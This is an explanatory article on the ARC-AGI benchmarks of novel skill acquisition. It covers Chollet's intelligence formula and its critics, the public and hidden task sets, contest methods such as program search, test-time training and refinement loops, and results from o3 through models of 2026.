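# Tests of novel skill acquisition: ARC-AGI and interactive game environments

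## What it means to measure skill acquisition

Tests of novel skill acquisition are benchmarks (standard sets of problems with a fixed scoring rule) that give an AI system tasks it has not met before. They are meant to measure how efficiently a system learns, whereas most AI benchmarks measure how well it performs. The best-known family is ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains three versions. Two consist of puzzles on small coloured grids, and the third consists of short games that come without instructions.

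Researchers care about these tests because a system that learns quickly from little experience might be capable of adaptive autonomy, which means entering an unfamiliar setting, learning how it works and pursuing a goal there without human help. Whether a score on ARC-AGI is evidence of this ability depends on what the score measures, and the tests rest on a particular and disputed definition of intelligence.

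### Having a skill and acquiring one

Suppose two programs learn a card game that is new to both, and each ends up winning 80% of its games. The first needed 50 practice games and the second needed five million. Their win rates are equal, but if the rules change, the first will probably play well again after a few dozen games, while the second may need millions more.

"On the Measure of Intelligence" (Chollet, 2019) defines skill as how well a system does at a given task, and intelligence as how efficiently it gains new skill from the knowledge and experience it has. Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence in machines because developers can raise it without improving a system's capacity to learn. They can supply more training data until nearly every situation in the test resembles one from practice. With enough data, even a lookup table could do well. Developers can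 also write their own understanding of the task into the program, as the engineers of early chess computers did. ARC Prize describes this as letting developers "buy" levels of skill, which hides how far the system itself can generalise.

It is reasonable to infer that a person who is good at chess is clever. Nobody is born knowing chess or has more than one lifetime to practise, so reaching a high level takes some general ability to learn. A computer can be programmed with knowledge of chess and can practise far more than any person, so its skill need not show the same ability. Earlier game benchmarks had this problem. *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's page for the 2025 preview of its games, says that agents for Atari video games relied on built-in human knowledge, ignored efficiency and never faced a truly hidden test set.

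A real case of unequal practice comes up in Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a podcast interview from June 2024. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed to a small language model by the competitor Jack Cole that had reached 35% on the original ARC puzzles. Chollet answered that Cole had first trained it on millions of generated puzzles of the same kind, whereas a five-year-old who had never seen one would get over half of them right. (He offered the figure for the child as a confident estimate, and cited no experiment.)

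### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, Chollet's measure for a single task is:

intelligence = (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version averages this over a range of tasks, weights each task by how much the tester values it, and allows for different courses of training the system might have had.

The quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the card game again, and call the shortest program that plays it at the required level "the solution". Say that the solution is 100 bits long. Then:

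- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches in the test, here 0.8.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one already has the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If what works in training also works in the test, it is close to 0. If the test calls for almost entirely new behaviour, it is close to 1.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before any training.
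- Experience is the share of the solution that the training data supply, added up over every step of training. Only relevant information that the system does not yet hold counts. Repeating a lesson it has learned adds nothing, but a lesson it fails to retain counts again each time, so the total can exceed 1.

Now take four learners that all reach a skill of 0.8. The numbers are invented.

| Learner | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
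|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Slow learner with the same lessons | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.12 |
| Program with most of the solution built in | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Program drilled on near-copies of the test | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

The quick learner started with 10 of the 100 bits and took 30 more from practice, so its score is 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.2. The slow learner, which went over the same material again and again, scores a tenth of that. The drilled program scores lowest, although it absorbed far less than the slow learner, because practising on near-copies left it almost nothing to generalise to. These scores are useful only for comparing learners on the same tasks.

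Nobody can carry out this calculation for a real system. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) points out that the length of the shortest program is uncomputable, and that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of it. He also shows that generalisation difficulty depends on the programming language used. Suppose that in one language the missing part of a solution is 1 bit long and the whole solution is 100 bits, which gives a difficulty of 1/100. In another language, every length might be greater by a million bits. The ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, so the same task goes from nearly the lowest difficulty to nearly the highest. Gurevich allows that one could in principle agree on a single language with as little as possible built in, but he doubts that the formal apparatus matters much to Chollet's approach and thinks it can serve as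 inspiration. That seems right, since the formula is most useful as a list of things that a tester has to control.

### Core Knowledge and the grades of generalisation

Controlling priors means deciding what every test-taker can be assumed to know. Chollet based his answer on developmental psychology. Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists have found that infants are born with, or very soon acquire, a few basic systems of understanding called Core Knowledge. People see the world as objects that persist and collide, recognise that some of these objects are agents with goals, and have a rough grasp of number and of simple geometry, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. An ARC task is supposed to require no other knowledge. For the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) rules out letters, digits, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and even the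 convention that green means "go".

The restriction follows psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills a person already has, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve a new kind of problem. A vocabulary test measures mostly crystallised intelligence. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of abstract shapes, is a standard measure of fluid intelligence and one of the models for ARC. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, argues that most current AI evaluations still test crystallised intelligence, including those with doctoral-level questions.

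Chollet also sorts systems by how much novelty they can handle. A program that sorts lists does not generalise at all, since its author has provided for every case. An image classifier shows local generalisation when it recognises a cat in a new photograph of the same kind as its training examples. Broad generalisation covers situations within a wide field that the designers could not have listed in advance. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. A system with extreme generalisation can cope with entirely new kinds of task that share only abstract features with anything in its past. The known examples are living things, especially humans.

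A task may be new to a program even though its developers knew about it and prepared the program for it. Chollet therefore asks for "developer-aware" generalisation, in which the task is new to the developers as well.

### What testers can count

Skill is the easiest of the formula's four quantities to measure, because testers can count correct answers. They can also control how much experience a system gets inside the test. Each grid puzzle comes with the same worked examples for everyone, typically three to five. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player gathers its own experience, so testers count its moves and compare them with those of first-time human players. This measure is called action efficiency.

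Designers try to hold priors and generalisation difficulty steady through their choice of tasks, but nobody measures either. Restricting tasks to Core Knowledge is meant to put all test-takers on an equal footing, and making each task unlike the others is meant to keep the difficulty of generalising high. The foundation has a rough check on how different two games are, which echoes the shortest-program idea. Two games are probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined.

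This works reasonably well for human test-takers but much less well for large language models, which are trained on a large part of the internet and a great deal of undisclosed data. An outsider cannot determine how much information about a given puzzle was in a model's training data, or how many similar puzzles were.

The problem has grown with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, these models can adapt to tasks somewhat further from their training data than earlier language models could, and the same ability lets them exploit subtler resemblances between training and test data. The paper describes how a developer might have a model generate puzzles in the style of the public ones and try to solve them, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning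 that led to correct solutions. Repeated often enough, this loop yields millions of practice puzzles. Even if the model has never seen a particular hidden puzzle, it has then practised on puzzles so similar that local generalisation is enough to solve it.

The foundation believes that something of this kind has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether by intention or by accident. Its evidence includes a transcript from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as digits, and although the test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code, the model's reasoning correctly referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC material. It is not evidence that the hidden puzzles had leaked, since anyone can download the public ones, and it does not show how much the exposure helped.

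### Public, semi-private and private tasks

Testers cannot check what a model has already seen, so they protect the novelty of their tasks by keeping them secret. ARC Prize divides its tasks into three kinds of set.

The public tasks show what the test looks like, and the public grid puzzles also serve as training material. Because anyone can see these tasks in advance, a high score on them is weak evidence of skill acquisition. To demonstrate this for the games, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

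The ARC Prize Foundation does not publish its semi-private tasks, but it uses them to test commercial models. Those models run on their owners' computers, so the foundation has to send the tasks to outside providers. In its testing policy, it says it requires providers to agree to retain no data, but acknowledges that some leakage may still build up. Partly for that reason, it plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

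The foundation shares the fully private tasks with only a small number of trusted parties. Scores on these tasks decide the ARC Prize competition, in which entrants submit a self-contained program that runs offline. *ARC AGI 2*, the page accompanying the second version's public tasks, rates the chance of leakage as low for the semi-private set and near zero for the fully private one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that state-of-the-art results count only if they are measured on these two hidden sets, to limit overfitting (fitting a system to the particular test) and contamination (test material in the training data).

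A smaller share of tasks is public in ARC-AGI-3 than in ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private games. The public set therefore now serves as a demonstration and offers little to train on.

Testers can also use the separate task sets to look for leaks. If the public and hidden tasks are equally hard for people, a system that does much better on the public ones has probably benefited from seeing them. The foundation calibrated the ARC-AGI-2 sets to match in difficulty, and it accepts an outside submission only if the public and semi-private scores are within 3 percentage points of each other. For ARC-AGI-1 it allows 10 points, because the public tasks are easier. It also tracks the gap over the years, because a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking. This evidence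 is ambiguous, since a model that solves nearly every task will also have a small gap. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation has contradicted itself on which set is harder. Its April 2026 paper calls the public games materially easier than the private ones, while its testing policy, as of November 2026, calls them harder than the semi-private ones and allows a difference of 15 points.

Keeping the tasks secret does not stop people from building their own knowledge into the software around the model. A model takes the test through a harness, software that shows it the task, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember from one step to the next. An elaborate harness may contain strategies that a person worked out in advance for this type of game, and then the score partly reflects that person's intelligence. The foundation distinguishes task-specific overfitting, where a system's builders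 knew the games on which it is later scored, from domain-specific overfitting, where they prepared it for ARC-like games in general. Hidden tasks prevent the first kind, but the foundation has only its own rules against the second. It reserves its official ranking for general-purpose systems that, as far as it can tell, nobody has specially prepared for the test.

### Objections to the definition

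Many people find it odd for a definition of intelligence to count knowledge against whoever is being measured, because most of what makes a doctor or an engineer valuable is what they have learned over the years. Patel asked Chollet why, if a language model has been trained on everything, it should matter that it performs badly on things it has not been trained on. He added that people learn more slowly than the definition suggests, since schoolchildren drill algebra for years before they can use it.

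Chollet conceded much of this. He said that a mind needs building blocks to put together a new solution, and that these come from knowledge and memory. But he replied that no amount of training can cover everything a system will meet, because the world keeps changing. Many insects get by on behaviour that evolution has fixed in their genes, and if the human environment had been as predictable, evolution would have fixed ours too. On his account, storing more solutions makes a system useful in a wider range of situations but no more intelligent. ARC Prize similarly calls the common definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable work, "a useful goal" but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

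Patel and Chollet disagree mainly about whether training on ever more data also makes a system better at learning. Patel thought it did. He cited a Google report on its model Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary in the prompt. Chollet's formula allows for this possibility. It counts priors only to the extent that they contain the solution to the task, so training that made a model learn faster without giving it the answers would raise its measured intelligence. Hidden tasks can help test whether training on more data has this effect.

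The choice of human priors as the baseline is harder to defend. As Patel noted, humans inherit knowledge of objects and space from evolution, and the test takes this knowledge for granted, while a language model receives the grids as strings of digits. Chollet replied that the grids are small and easy to write as text, and that the format cannot be what stops a language model, since one trained on some ARC tasks easily handles slight variations of them. This answers the practical worry about format but doesn't explain why the test should correct for knowledge from training data and not for knowledge from evolution.

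The 2019 paper answers more generally that every test makes assumptions, so the best a tester can do is state them openly and choose ones that humans and machines can share. Humans serve as the reference because, as ARC Prize puts it, they are the only proof we have that general intelligence exists. This convention is sensible, but it does not settle which humans to use. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Vahdati and colleagues cite a New York University study in which the average worker recruited online solved 77% of the easier public evaluation tasks.

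Some critics doubt that Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills captures intelligence at all. When Gurevich presented the definition to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, Valiant replied that Chollet certainly has a model, and asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Gurevich himself doubts that this efficiency is all we mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is one manifestation of it. The case for using ARC-AGI to study adaptation depends only on this weaker claim and some assurance that the tasks are still new to the systems being tested.

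## ARC-AGI-1 and OpenAI's o3

AI systems made slow progress on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, for almost five years. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on the benchmark's semi-private tasks. Researchers disagreed about whether o3 had gained a new ability to adapt or owed its score to computing power, practice on ARC puzzles and an improved ability to read large grids.

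### The puzzles

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver has to work out the one rule that turns every input into its output, then apply it to a new input. The grids are rectangles of up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. Each of the 1,000 puzzles has its own rule, so solving one does not reveal the rule for the next. An answer counts only if the grid has the right size and every cell has the right colour. Solvers now get two attempts at each test input, though the first contest allowed three. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, put the number of possible answers at 10^900 (ten colours for each of the 900 cells in the largest grid), so guessing is hopeless.

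Here is an invented puzzle of the same kind. In the first pair, the input is a black grid containing a single blue cell and a red L, three cells tall, with its foot pointing right. The output is a much smaller grid containing only the L, with its foot now pointing left. From this pair alone, the rule might be to keep whatever is red.

In the second pair, the input has a green shape of five cells and a red bar of two cells, and the output shows the green shape reversed. This rules out colour as the basis for choosing a shape and suggests size instead. A third pair, with a large yellow shape and a smaller grey one, fits this. The rule is therefore to cut out the largest shape and mirror it from left to right, since a half-turn would have put the foot of the L at the top. If the largest of three shapes in the test input is a blue hook that opens to the right, the answer is a grid just big enough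 for the hook, with the hook opening to the left.

The solver needs only a sense of objects, size and symmetry, all part of Core Knowledge. According to Vahdati and colleagues, most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take one or two steps of reasoning.

### Program search in the 2020 contest

Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, hosted the first ARC contest in 2020. It offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, who competes under the name icecuber, solved 20.6% of the 100 hidden tasks with a program that used no machine learning. It searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe how it worked:

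1. Wind wrote 42 functions that each turn one grid into another, for example by cropping it or filling in a shape. Some come in several variants, such as one for each colour, which makes 142 in all.
2. The program applies the functions to all of a puzzle's inputs at once, including the test input, and stores the resulting grids. It then applies the functions to those results, up to four steps deep.
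3. It keeps only one copy of each result. Two half-turns lead back to the original grid, for instance, so the program doesn't continue from there. The store can still grow to about ten million entries.
4. The program compares each entry with the example outputs. If an entry matches all of them, it already contains an answer for the test input, because the program has put that input through the same steps.
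5. If nothing matches exactly, the program lays several partial results on top of one another to get as close as it can. It then ranks its candidates by simplicity and submits the best three.

The invented puzzle would suit this method well. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, a 2023 paper that introduced a set of easier puzzles, Wind's operations include separating a grid into objects, picking out the object with the most coloured cells, and reflecting a grid. Three steps would therefore be about enough. But the program fails if a rule needs an operation that Wind did not write or too long a chain of operations, and each additional step multiplies the number of combinations.

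In terms of Chollet's formula, Wind's program had very strong priors. Wind studied the puzzles and wrote down what tends to happen in them, and the computer supplied the speed. He wrote that he did not feel his solution "brings us closer to AGI". The runner-up scored 19% with 50 hand-written operations and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising programs. Together, the two programs reached about 31%, and as of April 2023 nobody had done better on the hidden tasks.

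The contest also exposed a weakness in the benchmark. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the 2020 teams together solved 49% of the private tasks, all using some form of brute-force search. A machine could therefore solve nearly half of the test without learning anything, provided that enough people had written operations for it.

### Test-time training in 2024

By the time ARC Prize relaunched the contest in 2024, the best score on the private tasks had risen to 33%. Large language models did much worse without additional software. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%. The new contest offered over $1 million in prizes, including $600,000 for a score of 85%, and 1,430 teams entered. Their programs had 12 hours to solve 100 puzzles on one graphics processor with no internet connection, which ruled out the large commercial models.

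The leading entries used small language models and test-time training, which updates a model's weights on a puzzle's examples before the model answers. Normally, a language model's weights stay fixed while it reads the examples in its prompt.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) explain the method in detail in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They first trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on artificial puzzles to teach it the format. Then they dealt with each test puzzle separately.

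A puzzle with three examples can be turned into three practice puzzles with known answers, by hiding the output of a different example each time and keeping the other two examples intact. Akyürek and colleagues made further variants by reordering the examples, flipping and rotating the grids, and swapping colours, up to a limit of 250 practice puzzles per original puzzle. The model trained briefly on these. To save computing time, the researchers left its main weights unchanged and adjusted a small set of additional weights, which they used only for that puzzle.

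The model then solved several flipped or rotated versions of the test input. The researchers returned the answers to the original orientation and submitted the two most common ones.

Test-time training and voting together raised the score on the 400 public evaluation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. The researchers also tested the method on 80 of these tasks with parts of it removed. Without the flips, rotations and colour swaps, the model solved 55% fewer tasks. When all the tasks shared one set of additional weights, it solved 24% fewer. The second result suggests that the model was learning something about each task, not just getting more practice with the format.

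Akyürek and colleagues also combined their method with another group's system, which writes a program for each puzzle, and reached 61.9% on the public puzzles. They compare this with an average human score of 60.2%. Vahdati and colleagues take a figure of 77% for the average worker from the same human study, so whether a system matched the average person depends on which figure is used. On the semi-private puzzles, the combined system scored only 47.5%. Akyürek and colleagues suspected that these puzzles were of a different kind, and they acknowledged that they had tuned their settings on public ones. ARC Prize had some anecdotal evidence that the two sets were not equally hard for people, which makes it unreliable to compare scores between them.

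The contest's winning team, the ARChitects, used a similar approach. *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (2026) explains that the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on altered views of the puzzles and had it propose an answer for each view. The team cut off unlikely answers early and preferred those that stayed the same across views.

Sources give two figures for the best result of 2024, 53.5% and 55.5%, and both are correct. The MindsAI team scored 55.5% on the private tasks but chose not to publish its code. Only open-source entries could win, so ARC Prize gave first prize to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the lower figure, while *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on evolving programs for ARC, uses the higher one. Vahdati and colleagues mistakenly list 55.5% as the competition winner's score.

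Other researchers got good results from commercial models by having them search. The contestant ironbar, in *05 Solution Summary*, argues that there are only two ways to adapt to something new, searching and learning. On this view, the best contest entries learned, because they changed their weights for each puzzle. Ryan Greenblatt's system searched by having GPT-4o write candidate Python programs. It scored 43% on the semi-private tasks, where the same model had scored 5% with a single direct answer. Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an evolutionary search, an early example of the refinement loops that became common in 2025.

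### The test of o3-preview

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize presented the results of its own test at the same event. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the full figures. ARC Prize tested the model on 100 semi-private and 400 public tasks, at two levels of computing power that OpenAI chose. For each task, the model produced six samples, or complete runs at the puzzle, at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher level.

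| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Listed cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The costs are estimates, because the tested model had no public price. ARC Prize has recalculated them twice, most recently in December 2025 at $80 per million tokens. The $167 in the third row seems to be left over from an earlier calculation, since 111 million tokens at the new price come to about $22 per task. Willison's (2024) blog post *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives ARC Prize's original total for that row as $6,677, or about $17 per task. At any of these prices, o3 cost far more than the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

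On the semi-private tasks, the token counts work out to about 56,000 per sample at both levels. The extra money spent at the higher level therefore seems to have given o3 many more tries at each puzzle, rather than longer ones.

OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 puzzles. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

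### Adaptation, computing power or practice

Chollet, who wrote the announcement, called the result a breakthrough. He said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, an ability no GPT model had shown. On his account, older language models store millions of small programs learned from human text. They fetch the program that fits a prompt, but they cannot combine several into a new one when a task requires it.

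He thought o3 could do this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, probably with a second model to judge which ones looked promising. Each chain would serve as a new program, written in ordinary language. He presented this as speculation, since outsiders did not know how o3 worked. He said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score below 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power.

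One objection was that o3 had simply used far more computing power than its predecessors. This explains the difference between the two semi-private scores well. Going from 75.7% to 87.5% took about 172 times as much computing, a gain of less than two percentage points per doubling. It explains the 75.7% less well, since that score was already 22 points above Berman's on the same tasks. But even the lower-compute setting used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, roughly the length of two or three novels.

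Chollet replied that nobody could have got such results by giving GPT-4 more computing power. Greenblatt's 43% suggests that this is only partly right, because a model of the older kind could score much higher than 5% if a person wrote software that made it search. If Chollet's guess is correct, o3 was new in that the search was part of the system itself. ARC Prize also mentioned that a large ensemble of low-budget contest programs could now score 81% on the private tasks, which makes o3's score less astonishing than it looks beside GPT-4o's 5%.

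Critics also pointed out that o3 had been trained on ARC puzzles. The rules allow training on the public set, and contest teams had prepared their models with puzzles too. But the training makes it misleading to compare o3 with general-purpose models that had no such preparation. In Chollet's formula, experience counts against a system, and a model learns a lot from 300 puzzles about the format and the kinds of rule that puzzle writers like. Without a test of a version that had not been trained on the puzzles, no one outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped.

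The most specific criticism came from the blogger anokas, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, who sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their examples. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above about 512 cells. For o3, the limit was perhaps 4,096. Most ARC puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model that learns to handle slightly larger grids can suddenly solve most of the test. Grid size makes little difference to how hard people find a puzzle.

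The likely reason is the text format. Two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart, which makes objects hard to recognise. The model must also write out as many as 1,800 tokens while keeping track of its position in the grid. In several cases, o3's answer clearly reflected the right idea but skipped a row or had the wrong grid size.

anokas tested this explanation on o1-mini, a smaller and earlier OpenAI model, by duplicating every row and column of puzzles, which enlarges them but leaves the rule more or less unchanged. ARC Prize had recorded 57 puzzles that o1-mini could solve, and the model solved 39 of them on the first try when anokas ran them again. It solved 8 of the enlarged versions of those 39. Chance explains some of this drop, since the model also failed about a third of the puzzles when they were re-run at their original size, but it failed about four-fifths of the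 enlarged ones.

This is good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 partly measured how well a model reads large grids as text. It also weakens Chollet's reply to Patel that the text format could not be what held language models back. It is less conclusive about o3, because anokas had no access to that model and could not test it on enlarged puzzles. As anokas recognised, if grid size held the older models back, then ARC underrated their reasoning and exaggerated the improvement in o3's.

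### The released o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported much lower scores for the new model. On the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned only 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the rest as wrong. On ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules, it scored below 3% at both settings.

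ARC Prize gave no official score for o3's high setting because the model answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but the tasks it finished first tended to be easier, so that figure is not a reliable estimate of its accuracy on the whole set.

Nobody can say how much of the drop from 75.7% to 53% came from removing the ARC training, or how much each of the other changes contributed. The released o3 was a different model, used less computing power, and had been given the ability to process images and adapted for chat and other products. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC, but the puzzles were public, so the model had probably seen some of them.

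Even so, the April results support a narrower version of Chollet's claim. Without direct training on ARC or the computing power used in the December test, o3 still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o. Those two advantages therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, and reasoning models were probably better at working out simple rules they had not seen before. But a general ability to adapt to new tasks should have carried over, at least in part, to harder puzzles in the same format. Chollet had forecast a score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the model that OpenAI released scored well below that. In June 2025, ARC Prize reported that reasoning systems from every major laboratory had failed on ARC-AGI-2.

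The critics were right that the December scores overstated how general the model's ability was, but high scores no longer require thousands of dollars per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues report that by February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.88 per task, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 96% at $7.17. They attribute much of the fall in cost to running fewer samples in parallel. Later models no longer needed a thousand tries at each puzzle, though they may have benefited from ARC material in their training data.

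ARC Prize has since verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per task, and, in July 2026, 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the leading models, as these two scores differ by only half a task on a set of 100.

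## ARC-AGI-2 and the methods that solved it

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids, the worked examples and the two attempts per test input, but the rules were harder, and OpenAI's o3 solved only about 3% of the tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 95% for its latest model. In the offline contest, where programs could not use commercial models, the best score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. These gains came partly from methods that check and revise an answer many times before submitting it. But ARC Prize found signs that models had become familiar with ARC puzzles, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

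### What ARC Prize changed

Brute-force programs had together solved almost half of the private tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI, and its sets of tasks were not equally hard. *ARC Prize 2025* describes ARC-AGI-2's tasks as more complex, harder to generalise to, and more evenly spread in difficulty. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), they test whether a solver can interpret symbols and combine several rules, and they are designed to resist brute force.

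The rule in the invented puzzle was to cut out the largest shape and mirror it from left to right. A harder puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-2 might make the operation depend on context by putting a coloured frame around every grid. If the frame is grey, the solver mirrors the shape from left to right, and if it is orange, the solver turns the shape upside down.

The puzzle might also place two coloured cells in a corner, such as red beside blue, to show that a red shape must become blue. In the next example, the cells are green beside yellow. These cells are a symbol with a meaning specific to this puzzle, and a solver that treats them as another shape will fail. The solver has to work out the roles of the frame and the corner cells from about three examples, then apply both to the largest shape.

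A person needs a little longer for this than for the original puzzle, but a search program like the one that won in 2020 would need far longer. Johan Wind's 142 operations allow about 400 million chains of four steps, before the program discards duplicates, and about 58 billion chains of five. A plain chain of operations also can't easily express "if the frame is grey", so somebody would have to write a new operation for it.

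ARC Prize also began to report what each answer costs. Chollet's formula penalizes a system for prior knowledge and experience, but it has no term for computing power, so a system can make a thousand attempts at every puzzle without penalty. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently.

### How well people do

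ARC Prize tested the tasks on members of the public with no special training. Each task in the final set was solved by at least two people, but the average tester scored only about 60%.

The first result describes the tasks. Between two and ten people attempted each one, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. If only 30% of people can solve a task and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 85%, so ARC Prize would probably keep it. A test consisting of such tasks could meet the criterion even though most people would fail most of the tasks.

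The criterion is still useful because it shows that no task is broken or requires expert knowledge. But humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-2 only when the successes of a group are pooled. The 60% figure is more appropriate for comparing an AI system with a typical person, though the testers had not practiced the puzzles beforehand.

### From 3% to 95%

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
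| December 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software by Poetiq | 54% |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

The first figure comes from ARC Prize's paper on the new version and is consistent with the score of just under 3% that ARC Prize measured in April. The three December figures come from its review of that year's results (ARC Prize, 2025). The last figure comes from OpenAI's own table, so it deserves less confidence than an independent measurement. The increase is also small, since 2.5 points correspond to three tasks in a set of 120.

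The best score rose fastest between December 2025 and February 2026, gaining about 30 points. In December, the best verified system scored slightly below the average human tester. By February, Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for much longer, scored well above that average.

### Refinement loops

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In a refinement loop, a system repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it and uses the result to improve it. The loop can run inside a reasoning model or in software built around one.

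Inside a model, the loop takes place in the chain of reasoning. The model writes down a possible rule, tests it on an example, and tries another if the rule doesn't fit. In one transcript that ARC Prize published, Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its current solution "might not fully satisfy the puzzle's constraints" and then rechecks the arrangement of some boxes.

Models vary enormously in how long they reason this way. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro reached the answer in 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000. More reasoning gives a model more chances to catch a mistake, but this puzzle evidently did not require it, and the customer pays for the extra tokens whether or not they are needed.

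A loop in outside software makes the checking more systematic. Applied to the puzzle with the frames, it might go like this:

1. The software gives a language model the examples and asks for a rule, either as a computer program or as instructions in English. The model proposes cutting out the largest shape and mirroring it sideways.
2. The software applies this rule to each example input and compares the result with the known output. It can run a program directly, but it needs a model to carry out English instructions.
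3. The first example comes out right except for the colour. In the second, the shape is also the wrong way up. The software sends these errors back to the model and asks for a revision.
4. The model proposes a new rule that takes the frame and the corner cells into account. The software tests that one too, and continues until a rule reproduces every example or the budget runs out.
5. It then applies the best rule to the test input and submits the answer.

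Many systems develop several candidate solutions at once and build on the most promising. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), Berman described replacing the Python programs in his earlier evolutionary search with rules in plain English. He scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%. Another entrant, E. Pang, used Python and had the system build a library of reusable program pieces as it ran.

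The company Poetiq built the loop with the best-documented cost. According to TechTalks, the system generates a possible solution, receives feedback on it and analyses that feedback before continuing. ARC Prize verified that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to about $31. Poetiq itself reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

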